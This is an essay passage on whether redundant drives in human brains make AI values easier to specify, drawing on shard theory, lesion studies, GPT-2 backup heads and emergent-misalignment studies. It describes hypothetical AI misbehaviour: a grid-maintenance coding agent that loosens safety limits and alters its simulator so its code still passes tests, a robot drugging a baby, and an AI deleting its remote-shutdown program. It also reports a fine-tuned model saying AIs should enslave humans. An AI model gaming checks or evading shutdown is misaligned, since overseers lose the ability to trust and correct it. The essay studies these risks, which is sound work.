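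Developers also have a reason to relax the restraints on a system. Marklund and colleagues argue that much of the promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. To build a system that can do this, developers would have to reward results and let it search widely for ways to achieve them. A tightly restrained system would find fewer ways.

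Serious harm may not require anything close to control of the world. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut down when a sensor reading is too high, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An unskilled agent with the same objective would be much less dangerous because it would struggle to get any change to the software accepted. If it became more skilled, that obstacle would disappear even though its goals hadn't changed.

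## Whether backup in the brain makes values easier to specify

An engineer who leaves something out of an agent's objective might hope that the rest of the objective will make up for the omission. The brain sometimes works this way. In the earlier example, the father's dislike of the noise and his sense of duty are each enough to get him up for his crying baby. If most human values have this degeneracy, no single drive has to be exactly right, and a rough copy of human values might be good enough for an AI.

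### A value made of thousands of habits

The most developed version of this idea is shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed. On their view, a value is a collection of learned influences on decisions, or "shards", each active in certain situations, rather than a single goal stored somewhere in the brain. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences*, Turner describes a person who values candy. The person reaches for candy when they see it, plans to get some when they are hungry and low on sugar, and salivates when they hear the word. A lifetime of rewards has left them with a few thousand dispositions like these.

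If the person stopped salivating at the word "candy", they would still value candy. Turner thinks they would probably still value it if they lost many of the other dispositions, or if some became stronger and others weaker. People's values can also differ slightly without much practical effect. One student cares a little more about grades and practices test-taking tricks, while another cares a little more about learning and forgets a quiz because of a good physics book. Both will probably do well at school.

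But Turner also describes a change that would destroy the person's value. If the concept of flowers replaced the concept of candy throughout their brain, they would probably eat flowers when hungry. All of the dispositions would remain and still back one another up, but they would lead the person to the wrong thing. The concept of candy doesn't have to be perfect, since people with slightly different ideas of candy can still value it. But every disposition depends on that concept, just as both of the father's reasons for getting up depend on his hearing the baby.

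Turner also disputes the assumption that makes Goodhart's law so threatening, that an agent searches for whatever scores highest on its values. In his example, a mother wants her child to work hard. If the child cares only about what she would rate as hard work, a clever enough child will look for ways to fool her, but a child who cares about working hard has no reason to. Similarly, Turner argues, a smart agent that wants diamonds will avoid lines of thought that might corrupt its judgment, because it can predict that they would lead to fewer diamonds.

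This is a good reply to the worry that an agent will fool itself, but the agent might still want the wrong thing. Nate Soares, writing as So8res, doubts that training an agent around diamonds would make it care about diamonds. He expects it to value various things that went along with diamonds in training, and thinks the world that best satisfied those values would probably be full of something other than diamonds.

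Suppose the agent ends up wanting stones that are hard, clear and sparkling. In a jeweler's shop, all three desires might lead it to the diamonds. If it could manufacture anything, it might fill the world with cubic zirconia, a cheap imitation of diamond. Removing any one desire would probably not change that outcome. The agent would have plenty of backup and wouldn't be deceiving itself, but it still wouldn't make diamonds.

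### Faces without noses

Katja Grace objected that Yudkowsky's examples each delete a whole dimension of value. She thinks a system that learns from examples is unlikely to make that kind of mistake. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but programs that generate faces almost never do. She thinks leaving out boredom is a similar mistake, typical of someone trying to write down human values from memory.

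Grace also argues that human values are a region rather than a point. People would probably still disagree after a lot of reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Letting an AI with values inside that region decide the future might be no worse than letting some other human decide it. She concedes that this would be little comfort if training produced an agent that only pretended to share its designers' goals, because its real goals could be almost anything.

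The patients provide some support for Grace's view. AM lost most of her amygdala and still recognizes fear in other people's faces, and people born without pain learn to look after themselves. If brains this different can develop tolerable values, the range of tolerable values can't be tiny.

However, these people are all human, and most grew up with human parents who could correct them. Their minds are similar compared with the range that engineers could build. Some people also fall outside the tolerable region, including several with prefrontal damage from infancy, and others may seem tolerable only because they have little power. Grace notes that even particularly evil people usually behave acceptably because it is in their interests, and that such incentives would probably work on a narrower range of values in a more capable creature.

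Overlap between drives makes some errors harmless but not others. Suppose that two drives, A and B, should each have a strength of 1, and that only their total matters:

value = 100 − 100 × (A + B − 2)²

If A is 1.5 and B is 0.5, the errors cancel and the value is still 100. If both are 1.5, the value is 0. So having several drives helps if their errors are unrelated. An AI's errors may often be related, because the same training can distort several of its values at once. For example, if the people who rate its answers prefer confident ones, it may learn a skewed idea of both honesty and helpfulness.

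### Copying a father

Suppose an engineer builds a robot to look after a baby at night and gives it two motives. It dislikes the sound of crying, and it believes that a good carer keeps a baby from crying. Either motive is enough to send it to the nursery, so it would still go to the baby if a tester deleted one. That result wouldn't show that its concern for the baby is sturdy, because both motives make the same mistake of aiming to prevent crying rather than to keep the baby well. A robot that could get hold of a sedative might satisfy both by drugging the baby every evening.

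Now suppose the engineer copies only one of the father's motives, his dislike of the noise. On most nights the robot does what the father would do. But if the baby becomes ill and goes quiet, the robot does nothing, while the father would still worry because he believes he should look after his child.

If the father's motives were merely redundant, the engineer could copy either one and miss nothing. Degeneracy protects the father if he loses one motive, but it also makes it easy for the engineer to overlook one.

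### Watching what people do

Backup can also make it harder to work out what someone values. *Human Minds are Fragile*, a short blog post, argues almost the reverse. It claims that tiny physical changes can transform a person's conduct, so defining good values by simulating a human mind might be as hard as writing the values down. Its examples include LSD, damage to the vmPFC, and magnetic tampering with the amygdala that turns someone into a would-be serial killer. Commenters attacked the evidence, especially for the amygdala example, and one pointed out that nobody can predict very well what a lesion will do to a particular person, even for well-known conditions.

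A more interesting reply is evidently from Paul Christiano, whose proposal the post criticizes. He argued that a person is easier to specify if a slightly wrong model of them makes bad predictions, because a few observations will rule that model out.

By the same reasoning, a person's values will be harder to specify if his behavior hardly depends on which motive drives it. Suppose that a father who only hates noise and a father who only cares about his child would act differently on one night in 1,000. Someone who watched one of them every night for a year would have about a 69% chance of never seeing a night on which the two would act differently. The observer could predict very well what the father would do tomorrow and still not know what he valued. A powerful agent that had learned the wrong motive might then create situations in which the two motives constantly led to different actions.

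Observers can also ask the father why he got up, and the human writing that an AI learns from includes many explanations of why people look after babies. This should help a lot, although people don't always know their own motives. Many of the patients with frontotemporal dementia sincerely described a warmth that their families said was gone.

### Dozens of innate drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, treats human values as the product of many specific parts. In *Social drives 1*, he describes a reward function in the brain under which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and dozens of other things are good or bad. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly suggests that evolution built many specific training signals, which may teach different parts of the cortex what an animal needs to know.

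In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes two broad ways to build a safe brain-like AI. Engineers could try to control the AI's goals fairly directly. Or they could work out how some innate human drives work, especially the social ones, and build similar drives into the AI. The second approach might seem to benefit from the brain's backups, since an AI with many human drives might turn out decent even if engineers got a few of them wrong.

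People who lack some of these drives are a reason for doubt. In the comments on *6 reasons why "alignment is hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes suggests that sociopaths get little reward from other people's approval or from sympathy. He thinks the desire to dominate comes mainly from a different drive, which may still be strong in some of them. If he is right, weakening the kinder drives makes a person less kind and also leaves less to restrain the other drives.

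A talk in the *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1* goes further, arguing that high-functioning sociopaths show that a capable brain-like AI could have no inherent motive for compassion. In these people, intelligence and ambition evidently do not serve as a backup for sympathy. The speaker thinks an AI without that motive would be strictly easier to build than a compassionate one, because somebody would have to add the compassion.

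How social drives produce kindness is still unclear. Byrnes writes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that the human reward function leads to compassion "at least, sometimes", and that his hypotheses about how need much more experimental data. Even a perfect copy of the drives might not be enough to produce kindness, because their effects depend on a person's surroundings. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he gives the example of someone who takes pride in knowing all about Disney princesses, perhaps because they love the films or because the cool older kids at school are into them. With different schoolmates, the same drives might have made that person proud of something much worse.

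Whether extra drives make values harder to specify depends on how the drives combine. Suppose there are 30 drives, and engineers have a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. If all 30 are essential, the chance of success is about 21%. If the drives come in 15 pairs and one good drive in each pair is enough, the chance is about 96%. The lesion evidence suggests that brains have both arrangements. Adult mice starve without their AgRP neurons, but Roger still minds pain after losing three brain areas that seemed important for it.

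The list of things to get right is much longer if it includes what the body needs as well as what people consciously want. The body regulates its blood sugar, fights infections and destroys abnormal cells, mostly without the person knowing. An AI could damage these systems while giving people everything they asked for. For example, someone with an infection might ask the AI to get rid of their fever, even though the fever may be helping them recover.

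Still, engineers may not need to give an AI a separate goal for each organ. An AI that cared about people's health could learn what the liver does from a textbook, as doctors do. This again requires the right concept of health rather than plenty of backups.

### Knocking out parts of a language model

Researchers can remove parts of an artificial neural network much more precisely than a stroke removes parts of a brain. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found that several attention heads, small components that move information between words, copied the right name into the answer. When they disabled these heads, others that had contributed little before took over, and the model's preference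 for the right name fell by only about 5%.

Backups can arise in a network even if nothing in its training obviously requires them. GPT-2 might have learned to keep backups because its training included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout. When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later layer partly made up for the loss.

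These experiments show that a network can keep doing what it learned after losing a component, but not that it learned the right thing. Suppose a model had learned to answer with whichever name came first. It would get the sentence about Mary and John right, and backup heads might keep its answer right after it lost a component. But if the sentence began "When John and Mary went to the store", the model would say that John gave a drink to John, and the backup heads would help preserve that error.

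### Bad code and bad advice

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported a very different kind of change. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, about 20% of the model's answers to a selection of questions unrelated to code were harmful or hostile, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers to these questions.

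The model did not change in this way when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code was much the same in both cases, so the model seems to have responded to what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

This looks like good evidence for fragility, because narrow training damaged values that it never mentioned. If the model's honesty and its concern for users had been separate and could back each other up, training on code should not have weakened both. They may depend on something shared, such as the model's representation of the character it is playing. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this. It identified patterns of activity in the model that it linked to a "toxic persona", and found that a few hundred harmless training examples could largely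 undo the damage. A shared part can therefore make values easier to repair as well as to corrupt.

Research from 2026 suggests that the effect is not rare and is hard to confine. An expanded version of Betley and colleagues' work, published in *Nature* that January, reported misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases for some models. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models to give bad advice on only one subject. They succeeded when they penalized the models for changing their behavior on other subjects. Without that penalty, the models tended to become bad in general. This general bad disposition fitted the training examples more efficiently than the narrow one and was harder to disrupt with random changes to the network.

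Removing a component and retraining a model test different things. When researchers disable an attention head, they leave the rest of the network as it was and see whether it still works, much as neurologists test what a patient can still do after a stroke. Training can adjust many connections at once, in whatever direction improves the score. A model might keep working after the loss of any single head and still change completely after training on a few thousand examples. Similarly, a kind man might remain kind after a stroke but become cruel after years in a violent gang.

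An AI that learns the wrong goal in training is more like the man in the gang. Lesion studies and experiments on disabled attention heads are therefore poor guides to how easily a specification error could arise. Emergent misalignment is more relevant, but it doesn't show that small errors in a value are disastrous. The training examples all pushed the model in a harmful direction, and the researchers judged its answers to questions, not the effects of it optimizing the world.

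### Several reasons to refuse

Backup may be more useful for stopping an AI from doing terrible things than for giving it a perfect picture of the future. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, accepts for the sake of argument that value is fragile when an AI optimizes very hard for long-term goals. But he thinks developers don't need to build such an AI, and should instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to take rogue actions such as resisting shutdown.

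Carlsmith argues that the motives behind such a refusal can be somewhat strange or inaccurate as long as they lead to safe behavior in the situations the AI actually meets. He compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though specially made pictures can fool them in ways that would not fool a person.

Having several motives could help here. Suppose an AI has three reasons not to disable its off switch: it respects its instructions, dislikes deceiving people and wants humans to stay in control. If each reason fails in one in ten dangerous situations, and the failures are unrelated, all three will fail in only one in 1,000. Three slightly wrong ideas of happiness don't protect in the same way when an AI is choosing a future to build, because it can look for a future that satisfies all three and is still bad.

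But the failures may well be related. If the AI thinks of its off switch only as the red button on the wall, none of the three reasons will stop it from deleting the program that lets people shut it down remotely. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar danger, that an AI with long-term goals of its own will find a plan its scruples don't rule out. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that refusals could hold, especially in AIs of intermediate ability, but he considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power over people.
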